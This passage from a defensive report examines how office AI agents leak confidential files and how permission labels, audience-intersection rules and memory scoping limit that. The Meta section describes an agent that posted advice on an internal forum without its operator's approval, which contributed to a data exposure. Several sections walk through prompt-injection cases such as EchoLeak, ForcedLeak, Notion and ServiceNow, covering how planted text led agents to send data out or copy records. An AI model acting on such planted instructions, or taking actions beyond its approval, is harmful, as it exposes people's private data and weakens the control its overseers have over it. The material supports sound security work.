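Suppose 300 people can read the folder and 40 of them are restricted users. The other 260 people's agents can still send the plan out through the same channels as before.

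Restricting the 40 does leave an attacker with fewer agents to try. Suppose, for illustration, that each unrestricted agent has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the plan in a year. With all 300 unrestricted, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 per cent. With 260 unrestricted, it is about 23 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, the company would have to restrict all but ten of the readers' agents. In practice the chances aren't independent, because agents running the same product share its flaws and an attacker can send the same email to all 260. An attack that works on one agent will probably work on many, so restricting 40 may make even less difference than the calculation suggests.

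Restricting people protects a file when the restriction covers all its readers. If all 12 people who can open the salary records are restricted users, and the restrictions close every channel, Out(salaries) is empty. Many of HR's files may meet this condition, but a file stops meeting it as soon as HR shares it with a less-restricted user. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode roles have the same limit.

Correcting oversharing would shrink R(d), but it wouldn't remove Eli, whose access is deliberate.

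### Three conditions for a theft

Eli's agent won't normally email the plan to a stranger, even though it can. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions that together let an attacker make it do so: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control.

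One tool can meet more than one of the three conditions. An email tool can let an agent read private messages, read messages from strangers, and send messages out. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that met all three. It could read private code, read reports that anyone could file, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule, much like the ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

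- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions that do damage without sending anything out, such as deleting a record.

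| Condition | Dana's agent | Eli's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Salaries, the plan | Customer records, the plan |
| Untrusted content | CVs and incoming email | Prospects' websites and incoming email |
| Outbound channel | None that the administrator knows of | Outside email and the live web |

Dana's agent passes Willison's test for this kind of theft, and Eli's fails. Under Meta's test, Dana's agent might fail too if it can change HR records without approval. If a company applied either test only in departments it considers sensitive, such as HR and finance, every agent it checked could pass and the plan could still be exposed. To protect the plan, all 300 agents that can read it have to pass.

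Meta offers three ways to fix an email agent, but the first two would interfere with Eli's work. The agent could read email only from trusted senders, but Eli's job is to hear from people the company doesn't know yet. It could have no access to private data, but that would block the customer records it needs as well as the HR folder. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients and have a person check any others first.

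The last option depends on people checking carefully. Willison describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands. A salesperson might read an email to a customer more closely than the testers read code, but it would be rash to count on that.

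A more basic objection is that planted text may no longer work. Anthropic also had an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, try 72 prompt injection scenarios on coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in auto mode. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch an instruction to install an ordinary-looking software package that steals data.

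If results like these also hold for office agents, theft through Eli's agent becomes much less likely. But an accidental leak needs only two of the three conditions, private data and an outbound channel. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy. Eli might ask the agent to send a customer "the latest plan", meaning the delivery plan, and the agent might attach HR's plan instead.

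### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Security researchers have shown that outside text can make an employee's agent send out company data. Two cases from 2025 involved widely used products.

Aim Labs, now Cato AI Labs, discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker sent an employee an email from outside the company. Its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot about an everyday subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with company material and follow the email's instructions.

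Copilot was using the employee's access, so anything in its context could leak, including the chat history and any files or messages it had fetched. The employee's browser sent the data out as part of a web address that it opened automatically to display an image. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented this.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

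ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, which companies use to build agents on top of their Salesforce customer records. The outside text arrived through a public web form, such as one a visitor to a conference stand might fill in. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that the form saved the text as a sales lead. When an employee asked the agent to process the lead, the agent also followed hidden instructions in the text to collect email addresses from the customer database and send them to an outside server.

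Agentforce restricted where data could go, but its list of trusted web domains included one that Salesforce had let expire, so anyone could register it. Noma Security, which found the flaw, used that domain to demonstrate the theft. SecurityWeek describes only this demonstration, not a theft from a real customer. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. According to the news site Salesforce Ben, Noma thinks the flaw might have affected any organisation that used Agentforce with these web forms, particularly for sales and marketing. Companies are most likely to leave agents with outbound tools in those departments.

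Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, finds that in both cases the system checked that the employee could read the data, but not that the people at the destination could. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for such checks, but this description matches the accounts of the people who discovered the cases.

Other flaws came to light after these two were fixed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, describes flaws that Capsule Security found in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Attackers could again have used public forms to extract company data, and both vendors have issued patches. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* records another flaw, now fixed, that could have let an outsider obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

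The closest case to Dana and Eli's involves Notion, which teams use to share notes and documents. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with hidden text could make Notion's agent read a client list and send it to an outside site through the web search tool. As Willison observes, an attacker could steal the whole team's private data by tricking any user into summarising the PDF. That user had to be able to open the client list but didn't have to be the person who looked after it.

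These demonstrations show that a stranger's text can make an employee's agent send out data the employee can read. They did not test a company that had restricted one employee's agent and then lost a file through a colleague's. That case is an inference from the demonstrations and just one ordinary fact, that an employee with a restricted agent and a colleague with a less restricted one can open the same file.

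### Channels that nobody counted

EchoLeak is also a reason to doubt the figure of 260. Copilot was available only to employees, and Microsoft had tried to stop it from linking to outside sites, so an administrator would probably have listed no outbound channels for it. Several other products have had outbound channels that were just as hard to see.

- **Slack:** Anthropic once offered a connector that let agents post messages. Kolhe describes how an agent could put stolen data into a link, which Slack's preview feature would then open automatically. Anthropic withdrew the connector.
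- **Microsoft Copilot Cowork:** the agent could email its own user without approval, which sounds harmless. But the messages could contain images from outside sites, and opening one could send data to an attacker, as Willison reported in May 2026.
- **Claude Cowork:** the agent could connect only to a short list of sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the list. Researchers at Prompt Armor got the agent to upload a user's files to an account there that belonged to the attacker.

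The first two matter most for Dana, because an administrator might well let a restricted user's agent post in the company's Slack or email its own user. If Dana's agent has such a channel, C(Dana) isn't empty. So 260 is a minimum, and one overlooked feature could bring the figure back to 300.

### Attaching the restriction to the file

A company can attach the restriction to the plan instead of to people, so that any agent that reads the plan loses its outbound tools for the rest of the session.

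In 1973, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation described a model for military computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. One rule stops people from reading documents above their clearance. Another stops a program that is reading a secret document from writing to an unclassified one, even if the person running it may do each of those things separately. The second rule guards against hidden code that copies secrets somewhere less secret, and an agent that has read planted instructions poses a similar risk. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) generalised the levels to any set of security classes, with a relation that defines when information may flow from one class to another. Her model also assigns a class to any information that combines two sources.

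Costa and colleagues apply this to agents by labelling each piece of data with the set of people allowed to read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both. A session also has a label, S, which starts as the set of everyone. Each time the agent reads an item with label L, S becomes S ∩ L. The agent may send something to a group of recipients T only if everyone in T is also in S (T ⊆ S).

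Suppose 60 people work in sales, and 45 of them are among the 300 who can open the plan. One of Eli's sessions might go like this:

| What Eli's agent reads | Who may read that item | Session label afterwards | May it email a prospect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prospect's website | Everyone | Everyone | Yes |
| The reorganisation plan | 300 people | Those 300 | No |
| A record that only sales can open | 60 people | The 45 in both groups | No |

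If the website contains planted instructions to email the plan to an attacker, the agent may try. The system refuses the call regardless of the model's output, because the attacker isn't among the 300 people allowed to read the plan. It would also block a web search, because that would send the search terms to people outside the 300. The same restrictions apply in the other 299 people's sessions. If the system controls every channel, an agent that has read the plan can send data only to people allowed to read it, so Out(plan) is empty.

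The rule also covers channels inside the company. After the second step, the agent can post to a channel with forty members only if all forty are allowed to read the plan.

Dana would also benefit, because her agent could have web access again and would lose it only in sessions where it had opened a confidential file. Meta describes a simple version of this rule, in which an agent starts with internet access and loses outside communication when it moves on to internal systems.

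The confidentiality rule doesn't stop planted text from steering the agent. The text could still get Eli's agent to send the plan to the wrong person among the 300, or to send an embarrassing email before it has read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues therefore add a second label that records whether data comes from a trusted source. An agent that has read untrusted data can't take consequential actions. Applied strictly, this would stop Eli's agent from writing to a prospect after reading the prospect's website.

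### What the labels cost

The confidentiality rule alone would get in Eli's way. If he asks the agent in the morning whether the plan changes his territory, he can't use the same session to write to a prospect in the afternoon. He can start a new session, but he'll lose any useful context from the first. He may also not know why the agent has stopped working. A search for "Leeds" could return one line of the plan among twenty results and restrict the session, even if that line is irrelevant to his question.

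Labels also spread. If the agent saves notes from the session shown in the table to the sales folder, only the 45 people in both groups may read them. Another agent that reads the notes takes on their label, and so does anything it then writes. After a few months, much of the sales folder could carry labels from a document few people remember. People would then ask for exceptions, and an administrator who granted them freely would remove the protection.

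Some exceptions are unavoidable. For example, a customer's price may come from a confidential price list that the customer isn't authorised to read. An authorised person then has to release that one figure, which is called declassification. This brings back the human approval the rule was meant to reduce, but only for messages that use confidential material.

The labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. If a company copies its labels from the file store's permissions, any permissions that are too broad carry over to the labels.

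An agent can also reveal confidential information through its actions, without sending any confidential text. Suppose Eli tells the agent to book a hotel for next year's sales conference only if the plan keeps the sales team. If the hotel receives a booking, it could in principle infer that the plan keeps the team. To prevent this, a system would have to forbid almost every outside action after an agent had touched confidential data, as the blunt session rule does. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive and settle for a weaker guarantee, called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not inferences like the hotel's.

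### FIDES and CaMeL

To reduce these costs, Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that lets an agent work with text it hasn't read. Suppose Eli wants a summary of a prospect's last three emails sent to his manager:

1. The planner, the model that chooses which tools to call, requests the emails.
2. FIDES stores their text under a variable name and shows the planner only the name.
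3. The planner has a second model, which has no tools, summarise whatever is under that name. FIDES stores the summary under another name.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary, and FIDES puts the text in.

The planner never reads what the prospect wrote, so planted text can't change where the message goes, though it could still distort the summary. Each stored text keeps its own label, which FIDES checks before sending the message, while the planner's session stays unrestricted. In principle, the same method would let Eli's agent handle the plan without losing its tools for the rest of the day.

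The planner sometimes needs a fact about the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The design lets the second model supply that fact only as a yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a company can let the planner act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 attacks. Without checks on tool calls, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude attacks that only altered the text of an answer.

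The checks made both agents less useful. This is the percentage of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged across the four columns, the ordinary agent fell from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES reached 50, so the hidden variables recovered 8 of the 42 points lost. Many of the remaining failures were correct refusals. In several banking tasks, the user wanted the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o used variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Both models are now far behind the best, so the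 loss in completed tasks is probably smaller today than these figures suggest.

The test is less useful for judging how well a file like the plan would be protected. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, a shortcut no company has. In the test, FIDES also hid text only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The results are good evidence that label checks stop strangers' instructions, but they don't measure what happens when confidentiality labels spread through a shared folder for months.

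CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works on similar principles, with a planner that writes its plan as computer code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) continues this line of research, again using labels for trust and permitted readers. It treats both earlier systems as versions of Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that does the planning.

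Other researchers have tried to limit how far labels spread. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those parts alone. If the line about Leeds didn't influence the answer, the answer wouldn't carry the plan's label. RTBAS, another 2025 system, applies a related method to agents. These methods depend on correctly identifying what influenced the model, so a mistake could remove a label that should have stayed.

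Whoever builds the agent has to put such a system in place. Willison said in 2025 that defences designed for developers were no help to people who combine tools themselves. An administrator who buys an assistant and switches on connectors similarly depends on the vendor to provide labels that follow the data through a session.

### Looking for dangerous combinations in advance

Labels take effect while an agent is running, but a company can also check its agents' permissions before turning the agents on. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege isn't enough for this check because it considers one identity at a time, while agents can combine their permissions. The paper gives a method for finding these combinations.

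The company first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then departments, then files and systems. The distance between actions on two different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If the plan sits directly under HR and the customer database directly under sales, the only branch they share is the whole company, so D is 0. With F at 1.75, a value Parisel uses for highly sensitive resources, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875. For two equally sensitive resources directly under the same department, D is 1 and the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

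The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps the arrow only if the agents' permissions differ by more than a threshold the company sets. It then checks whether any agent's reach is too wide when it includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, whether the company has approved each arrow, and whether any agents could "collude".

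Agents can collude without intending to. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. Neither has unusually wide permissions, but the first can influence the decision on its own request. Someone reviewing each agent separately could easily miss this.

If Dana can edit the plan, her agent can write something that Eli's agent reads. With a threshold of 0.5, the method draws an arrow from her agent to his and counts his outside email as part of her agent's reach. The administrator would then see that restricting Dana's agent hadn't contained it. But if Dana and Eli can only read the plan, the method draws no arrow between their agents for sharing it, whatever the threshold. The analysis could therefore show no connections among the plan's 300 readers even if 260 of their agents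 could send it to a stranger.

The limit on a single agent's reach might still catch Eli's agent, because the agent combines HR's files with sales tools. But Parisel's distance measures how far apart two resources are in the tree, regardless of what the agent does with them. If the email system also sat under sales and was no more sensitive than the customer database, reading the plan and the database would look just as dangerous as reading the plan and emailing a stranger. A company with many agents that work across departments would get many warnings and little help in ranking them.

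Parisel has so far applied the method only to an invented company, and presents it as a way to find arrangements that need review. The method doesn't represent time, so it can't distinguish an agent that reads the plan before writing to a prospect from one that reads it afterwards. For this leak, a company would learn more from a simple list of everyone who can open the folder, marking those whose agents have an outbound channel. In the example, the list would have 300 names and at least 260 marks, including one for Eli.

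## What goes wrong when people with different permissions share an agent or its inputs?

Confidential material can do harm without leaving the company. Dana's agent has no outside email or live web access, but if it can post in the company's chat tool, it can still show salary records to the intern. The intern can also write something that Dana's agent later reads, and the agent may act on it with Dana's access.

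### A finance chief's agent in a chat channel

In South's hypothetical example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data, but some members of the channel are not. The agent works under the officer's permissions, so it can fetch salaries and put them in an answer that the whole channel reads.

The payroll system checks the officer's permissions, but OAuth does not check who else will read the result. Its designers intended it for one person who authorises an app and then receives what the app fetches. South wrote in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by a group.

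In Kolhe's more detailed version of the story, the channel is in Slack, and a junior analyst asks for the third-quarter compensation budget, wanting only a total. The agent retrieves executives' salary schedules along with the budget spreadsheets, and the analyst learns what the chief executive earns. Kolhe argues that a disclosure like this can breach the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, even though the data stays inside the company.

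Running the agent on end-user credentials instead of the finance chief's maker credentials would fix the problem in Kolhe's version. But it wouldn't help if the finance chief asked the same question in the same channel, because the agent would be using the right person's credentials and everyone else there would still see the answer.

### Using only what everyone may read

Kolhe proposes that an agent answering a group should use only data that every member of the group may read. If T is the set of people who will see the answer, and F(p) is the set of files that person p may read, the agent may use:

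U(T) = ⋂ F(p), over every person p in T

At the invented company, Dana can read the leave policies, the reorganisation plan and the salaries. Eli can read the policies, the plan and the customer records. The intern can read only the policies.

| Who will see the answer | What the agent may use |
|---|---|
| Dana | Policies, plan, salaries |
| Eli | Policies, plan, customer records |
| Dana and Eli | Policies, plan |
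| Dana, Eli and the intern | Policies |

If Dana asks how many sales posts the plan would cut, the agent can answer in a private chat or in a channel with only her and Eli. If the intern is also in the channel, the agent can't use the plan, even though Dana asked.

Dana and Eli get less from the agent together than either gets alone, because Eli can't read the salaries and Dana can't read the customer records. So a company can't always get the same result by giving the agent the access of the channel's most junior member.

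In Kolhe's design, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Dana asks her question in the channel.
2. Before the agent searches for anything, an authorisation service looks up the channel's members and works out what all of them may read.
3. The service issues the agent a credential that covers only that material.
4. The agent searches with this credential, and the file store leaves the plan out of the results.

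The third step is likely to be difficult. OAuth permissions tend to be broad, so a file store may be unable to issue a token for an arbitrary list of files. South thinks fine-grained authorisation, which decides access item by item, could solve the problem, but expects "complexity and challenges" in implementing it.

A company could instead let the agent read everything Dana can and scan each answer for confidential material before it appears. Kolhe regards scanning as a backstop. Keeping the plan out of the model's context avoids relying on a scanner, which can miss a paraphrase.

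The label check that Costa and colleagues built similarly compares recipients with permitted readers, but does so when the agent tries to send something. Checking before the search has a practical advantage, because the agent can still write a useful answer from whatever the group may read. With the later check, it might read the plan and then be unable to post at all.

### One junior member can empty the answer

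The rule excludes more documents as a channel grows. If 90 per cent of staff may read a document, the chance that forty members picked at random can all read it is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. Real channels aren't random, since people who work together tend to have similar access, but adding one intern or contractor who can't read a document is enough to remove it from every answer.

People will find this annoying, and they may respond by giving the intern wider access or moving the agent back to the finance chief's credential. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, knowingly accepts this drawback. Liu applies the same rule to facts an agent has learned in conversation, and proves that a smaller group always gets at least as much information as a larger group that contains it. Dana can therefore get her answer by asking in private, and the agent could offer to reply there.

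Liu's version can withhold a fact that everyone present already knows. Suppose the agent learns about an office move in one chat with Dana and Eli and in another with Dana and the intern. It now has two notes, but neither lists all three people, so it can't use either one in a channel with all three. To share the fact there, the software would have to determine whether the two notes state the same thing, and a mistake could leak something that only one of them contained.

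*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, a later paper by Liu (2026), describes a system in which an authorised person can make an exception by releasing one item to one exact group. The permission doesn't extend to anything the agent later derives from that item, so the exception can't spread unnoticed through the agent's notes.

An empty answer can also mislead. Liu's system gives the same "not found" response whether an item is missing or the people present aren't allowed to see it, which stops the intern from learning that a secret file exists. But if the intern asks whether the company plans to cut jobs and the agent finds nothing, the intern may take that as a denial. A safer design would add the same sentence to every answer in the channel, explaining that the agent uses only what all members may read. Because the sentence would always appear, it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had left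 anything out.

### People who read the answer later

Suppose the agent answers Dana's question on Monday in a channel that contains only her and Eli, and the intern joins on Wednesday. If the chat tool shows old messages to new members, the intern can read about the cuts. The agent followed the rule when it posted the answer, but nothing rechecked the message when the intern joined.

In Liu's later design, the software checks the channel's membership again each time it calls the model, so the agent's next answer would take the intern into account. If someone leaves, that also takes effect at the next call. Joining or leaving doesn't affect text already in the channel.

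A company could calculate the intersection of permissions over everyone who can join a channel, instead of everyone who has joined. In a channel open to all staff, the agent could then use only what all staff may read. This is safe but limits the agent to documents like the leave policies. Alternatively, the agent could post a link to the plan instead of quoting it, and the file store would check the permissions of each person who clicked, including the intern on Wednesday. People would lose the convenience of an answer in the channel, but that may be acceptable for a few sensitive folders.

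People cause the same problem when they paste from a document into a channel, and access rules don't stop them. But an agent that answers all day in dozens of channels will probably leave behind many more such messages.

### What the agent remembers

Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software searches when a new question arrives. Suppose Dana tells the company's shared agent in a private chat that Eli's job is at risk, and the agent saves a note. Later, in a channel that includes Eli, someone asks who could lead a project next year. The note is relevant, so the software may add it to the model's context. The agent hasn't opened a file, so no file store checks anyone's permissions.

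In Liu's design, each note lists the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent can use the note only if everyone in the current conversation is listed. Monday's note doesn't list Eli, so the agent can't use it on Thursday.

As in Costa and colleagues' system, only people allowed to read every source may read a summary of them. If one chat includes Dana and Eli and another includes Dana and the intern, only Dana may read a summary of both. The software can write a separate summary for each group so that fewer people lose access. It withholds any summary whose sources it can't fully trace. One store in the earlier version of the system held combined descriptions of people and projects with no record of where each fact came from, so Liu withheld those descriptions from everyone except the agent's owner.

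Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated sets of conversations. One system searched all its notes without any check, and another kept a separate memory for each session. A third searched everything, then removed forbidden notes from the 20 best matches. Liu's two versions removed forbidden notes before ranking the rest. The last column below shows the share of useful, permitted evidence that appeared in the top five results.

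| Memory search | Contexts with forbidden notes | Permitted evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0% | 74.0% |
| Search first, then remove forbidden notes | 0% | 97.2% |
| Remove forbidden notes, then search | 0% | 97.2% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the software removes every forbidden note. The check also made the agent better at finding what it was allowed to use. Without it, similar facts about other people crowded out the right ones. On one type of question, adding eight such facts cut the share of evidence found from 97.4 to 61.6 per cent, while Liu's versions stayed at 97.4. These figures count only evidence the group was entitled to see, so they don't measure how often the rule would leave people without an answer.

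The 82 per cent measures what reached the model, but its answers didn't necessarily include that information. Liu checked the answers for one kind of mistake, where another person's fact replaces the right one, and found it in only 7 of 9,984 answers from the unchecked system. That was too few for the planned statistical test to show that the rule reduced such mistakes.

Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant, whose owner belongs to every audience. It works for an agent that only Dana uses, but not for the leave agent she shares with the company. If Dana counted as that agent's owner, she could retrieve whatever the intern had told it about a medical absence. A shared agent needs a rule that gives nobody an automatic right to its whole memory.

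### Wrong permissions and mistaken identities

The intersection rule stops an agent from widening people's access, but it is only as accurate as the permissions that go into it, as Kolhe acknowledges. Dana's seating plan, which left out the people whose jobs would be cut, was on a site open to all staff. Every channel would therefore pass the test for that file, and the agent could post it anywhere. Everyone in the channel could already have opened the file, but most would never have looked, and a post puts it in front of them all.

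The software also has to identify everyone in the conversation. If it can't, Liu's rule is to treat the conversation as public and use only public material. This fallback worked as intended in all 16 scenarios that tested it in the earlier paper. But if the software identifies the wrong person with high confidence, it will apply the rule to the wrong list of names.

Meta may have had a problem of this kind with Muse, its agent for consumers. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees complained of messages that seemed meant for other people. One employee received two bank balances, though he had never discussed banking with Muse, and feared they were someone else's. The employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts, but this was unconfirmed. Muse had also invented information about purchases, so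 it may have invented the balances too.

### Who promotes the rule, and what it would have stopped

Several of the people recommending this rule work for companies that sell products for applying it. Kolhe's employer, Okta, published the same article on its own site, and it lists fine-grained authorisation as one of the three foundations of its security product for agents. WorkOS, another identity company, recommends the same rule, using its own example of a finance assistant in Slack. WorkOS also supported South's time on the OpenID Foundation paper, although South is more cautious about the remedy than either company. The rule isn't only a sales argument, though, since Liu, an independent researcher, arrived at much the same one.

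But Kolhe overstates what the rule would have prevented. The article argues for the rule using four flaws from 2025, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. In the EchoLeak attack, the employee was asking Copilot a question in private, so the only expected reader was someone with a right to everything Copilot fetched. An intersection calculated before the search would have let all of it through, because the attacker's server wasn't a member of any conversation. The same is true of ForcedLeak. To stop either attack, the system would have needed to check where the data was going before it left.

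The rule therefore works well for the finance chief's problem but does little to prevent theft. A company whose agents post in shared channels needs the check before the search to cover the people it knows about, and another check before sending to cover everyone else.

### A ticket that waits for an administrator

A person with little access can also leave text where an agent with more access will read it. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni demonstrated this in 2025 with agents in ServiceNow, the IT request system.

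Costello created an account that could submit support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and wrote instructions in the description of one of its tickets. An administrator then used an agent to categorize the ticket. By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, so this agent had the administrator's access when it read Costello's text. Although ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on, the agent followed the instructions, and Costello's ticket ended up with the contents of another ticket, which the account had no permission to open.

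This was another confused deputy, but it involved two agents. The agent that sorted tickets didn't need a tool for editing them, because ServiceNow let agents find and call one another, and a second agent that could edit records did the copying. By default, agents could find others and be found, and ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if they served the same channel. An administrator who checked only the sorting agent's tools would have concluded that it could do little harm. In other tests, Costello's text led agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

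ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. Customers who want to prevent the attack have to change their own settings.

The same thing could happen at Dana's company if her agent sorts requests to HR. The intern could submit a request with hidden text that makes the agent copy salary records into that request. The agent wouldn't need email or web access, because the intern can read the data in the request. An administrator who looks only for channels that lead outside the company would miss this one. To catch it, the administrator would also have to treat text from colleagues as untrusted, which few companies do with a form that only employees can fill in.

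The important distinction here is between reading what the intern wrote and writing to a record the intern can open. Before the agent edits the request, the system could check that everyone who can open it is also allowed to read everything the agent has read in that session. If the system enforced this regardless of what Dana or the intern wanted, it would be an example of mandatory access control. The check would keep the salaries from reaching the intern, but it wouldn't stop hidden text from getting the intern a more powerful role, because that attack doesn't need to move any confidential data.

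Costello recommends that a person approve each action by tools that edit records or send email. That would catch the change of role if the approver reads the request properly. Costello's other main recommendation is to put agents in small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that edits them. This limits an attack to what the agents in one team can do, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Costello also recommends continuous monitoring, which AppOmni sells.

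### An outsider posing as an administrator

Costello found a separate flaw in ServiceNow that didn't depend on planted text. Companies can let employees message ServiceNow from other services, such as Slack, and ServiceNow must match each message to an employee's account. In connections built for AI agents, it accepted an email address alone as proof of identity, according to AppOmni. An outsider with no account could pose as an administrator and have an agent carry out instructions with that person's permissions. In a demonstration, Costello used the flaw to create a new account with full administrator powers.

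AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Without the agents, the flaw would have been much less serious. Costello considers the impersonation alone a fairly small risk, since an outsider could at most have messaged support staff under someone else's name, without seeing the reply. But ServiceNow also supplied every customer with an example agent that could create almost any kind of record. An outsider could run an active agent through this route even if the customer had never made it available in a chat channel. ServiceNow removed the example agent after Costello's report. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a public record of the flaw, lists it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

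This is the fourth of Kolhe's examples, and the audience rule would not have prevented it, because the system treated the attacker as an administrator entitled to the data. Stronger proof of identity would have stopped the attack at the start, and Costello recommends requiring a second form of identification before ServiceNow links an outside user to an account. Withholding the record-creating tool would have limited what the attacker could do after getting in. Costello also advises companies to approve agents before they go live and to remove unused ones, which would have caught an example agent that a customer had never chosen to deploy.

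### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a breach without opening any confidential data itself. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the answer was meant only for the engineer.

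A Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an AI agent, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

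Clayton also argued that the agent had only answered a question, which a person could have answered just as badly. He added that the employee knew the reply came from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the incident. Much of this is fair, since people post bad advice on technical forums every day and a person made the change that exposed the data. The Verge replies that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it. A person would also have had to decide to post the advice, but nobody decided to post the agent's answer.

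The agent could have been allowed to analyse the question but not to post on the forum without the engineer's approval. If the forum's server had enforced this, only the engineer would have seen the answer at first. The engineer would then have had a chance to spot the mistake, but might have missed it and posted the answer anyway. Restricting the agent's access to sensitive data wouldn't have helped, because it never used any.

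If, as Meta argues, a person could have given the same bad advice, the company also needs a check that works whether the advice comes from a person or an agent, such as a second person's approval for any change that opens sensitive data to more staff. At Dana's company, the administrator could let agents draft posts but not publish them, and could also require a second person's approval before any employee opens an HR folder to everyone.

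## What do experiments show about models and enforced permissions?

If models could reliably judge what to keep private, a company could give Dana and Eli the same agent and trust it with the reorganisation plan. Researchers have tested that judgement by giving agents confidential data, a way to send it out and an ordinary task. Others have tested controls that work whatever the model does.

### Ordinary tasks with nobody attacking

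*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The test had 12 tasks from office work, customer service and personal errands. Each institute designed six, and both ran all 12 in environments they had built separately. The agents had tools such as email, calendars, databases and file stores, and could come across files unrelated to the task.

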